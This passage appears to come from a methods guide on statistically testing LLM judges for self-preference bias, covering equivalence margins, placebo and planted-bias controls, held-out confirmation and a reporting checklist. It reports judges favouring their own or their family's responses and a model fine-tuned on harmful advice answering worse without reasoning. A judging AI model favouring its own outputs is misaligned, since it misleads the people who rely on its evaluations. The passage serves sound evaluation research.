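Showing equivalence takes a large sample. With a standard deviation of 30 points and a true bias of zero, an analyst needs about 860 examples for an 80% chance of showing that the bias is within 3 points. If the true bias is 1 point, the number rises to about 1,400.

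### Choosing the margin

The margin should come from the decision that the judge's votes will affect. For a leaderboard, the gaps between neighbouring models are a natural guide. Awuni and colleagues found that the median gap in the top ten of AlpacaEval 2.0 was 1.09 points, and that the 6.7-point family preference they measured exceeded eight of the nine gaps. They caution that this compares only the scale of the numbers, because their figure is the extra share of votes that a family receives from its own judge, while AlpacaEval reports a model's win rate after adjusting for length.

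The difference from a matched-proxy test applies only to comparisons that the judge lost, so an analyst has to convert it before comparing it with such a gap. Suppose a judge loses 30% of its comparisons and favours itself only in those. A difference of $d$ points on the losses then raises its overall self-vote rate by $0.30d$ points. To keep the increase below 1.09 points, $d$ must stay below 3.6 points. For a judge that loses 10% of its comparisons, the limit is 10.9 points.

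*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the groups of models it was designed to distinguish differed by 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because annotators typically disagree by more than that. Annotator disagreement is a weaker reason, since a difference between two averages can matter even when it is smaller than the noise in a single score.

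*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* classes a competent judge as objective if its estimated bias is at most 8 points, a cut-off set at three to four standard errors. A larger study would have smaller standard errors and thus a lower cut-off, although the same amount of bias would matter in practice. The paper also compares only the estimate with the cut-off, not the 90% interval. The intervals of the three judges it calls objective do all lie within 8 points, if the pairs are independent.

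Llama-3.2-3B would pass a much stricter equivalence test, because its 90% interval lies within 1 point of zero, even though its votes followed the order of the responses. An equivalence test is therefore informative only if the experiment could have detected a bias.

### Controls with a known answer

A control run with a true effect of zero checks whether a method finds bias where none exists. Kaplan, who studied how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, had 40 model configurations answer the same questions twice and compared each configuration's two sets of answers. On questions about self-interest, the 95% interval excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations, the number expected by chance. Six or more would have suggested that the standard errors were too small.

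A bias study could run a similar check by comparing a judge's votes with a repeat of the same votes, but this would not reveal poorly matched proxies. To detect those, the analyst can pick an unrelated model, treat its losing responses as if the judge had written them, and rerun the whole analysis. If the judge appears to favour strong models and disfavour weak ones, the matching has not controlled for quality.

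Awuni and colleagues shuffled the family labels as a placebo. The real labels produced a larger family preference than 96.2% of the shuffles did (p = 0.038). If the team shuffled the four labels among the four judges, only 24 assignments were possible, so the p-value could hardly have been smaller.

Planting a bias tests whether a method can find an effect that exists. In an earlier study, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), Kaplan ran two versions of a model with known defects, having registered beforehand that he expected quality losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points. The method detected both losses in the right order, but the measured losses were about twice as large as predicted.

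Kaplan's later study also planted changes by fine-tuning models on data with different shares of harmful advice. With 75% harmful data, a model that reasoned before answering stayed within 3 points of a model trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, the same model gave the desired answer 30 points less often. An equivalence result therefore holds only for the settings tested, and a judge that seems fair when it reasons may not be fair without reasoning.

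In a bias study, the analyst can add 5 points to the judge's recorded vote probabilities for its own responses and check that the estimate rises by 5 points. Arawjo tested statistical methods in a similar way by simulating judges with biases of 0.03, 0.07 and 0.30 standard deviations, as well as judges that compress or stretch the rating scale. Such simulations check only the calculation. To check the judge itself, the analyst can instruct it to favour responses with some harmless feature and see whether the measured votes change.

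The "own" label used by Chae and colleagues serves much the same purpose. It raised the same judges' scores, so the near-zero result in the blind ratings cannot be due to scores that never change.

### Confirmation on new data

Corrections for multiple tests account only for the tests the analyst counts, not for judges, prompts or exclusion rules chosen after looking at the results. Testing the final hypothesis on new examples accounts for those choices too. Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behaviour, and Kaplan then wrote new questions for the two with the clearest changes. Desired answers about self-interest dropped by 12 points on the new questions, compared with about 18 in the preliminary run. Kaplan had expected some shrinkage, because effects chosen for their size tend to be smaller when tested again.

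Awuni and colleagues set aside 66 of their 200 prompts for confirmation before the analysis. The 62 usable prompts showed a family preference of 6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 3.9 to 8.6. The overall figure of 6.7 points includes these prompts, and the other 132 imply about 6.9, so the effect was only slightly smaller in the confirmation set. Their rerun with smaller judges used the same 66 prompts and responses, so it checks the judging setup but adds no new examples.

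Held-out data can also reduce the number of tests that need correction. An analyst who screens 54 combinations on half of the prompts and tests ten of them on the other half has to correct for only ten tests.

### What to report

A report of a bias test should state:

- the null hypothesis, its direction and the benchmark for quality, and whether the analyst fixed them before seeing the data;
- the judge's version, instructions and settings, including whether it reasons before voting;
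- the numbers of prompts, comparisons and judges, and every exclusion;
- how the analysis handles presentation order, and how often swapping the responses reverses the verdict;
- the estimated bias in points or vote probability, with a 95% interval and the unit of clustering;
- the number of tests, including unpublished ones, with the correction and the original p-values;
- the minimum detectable effect, and for any claim of "no bias", the margin, the reason for it and the 90% interval;
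- the results of control runs with no bias and with a planted bias;
- which results come from examples that played no part in choosing the hypothesis.
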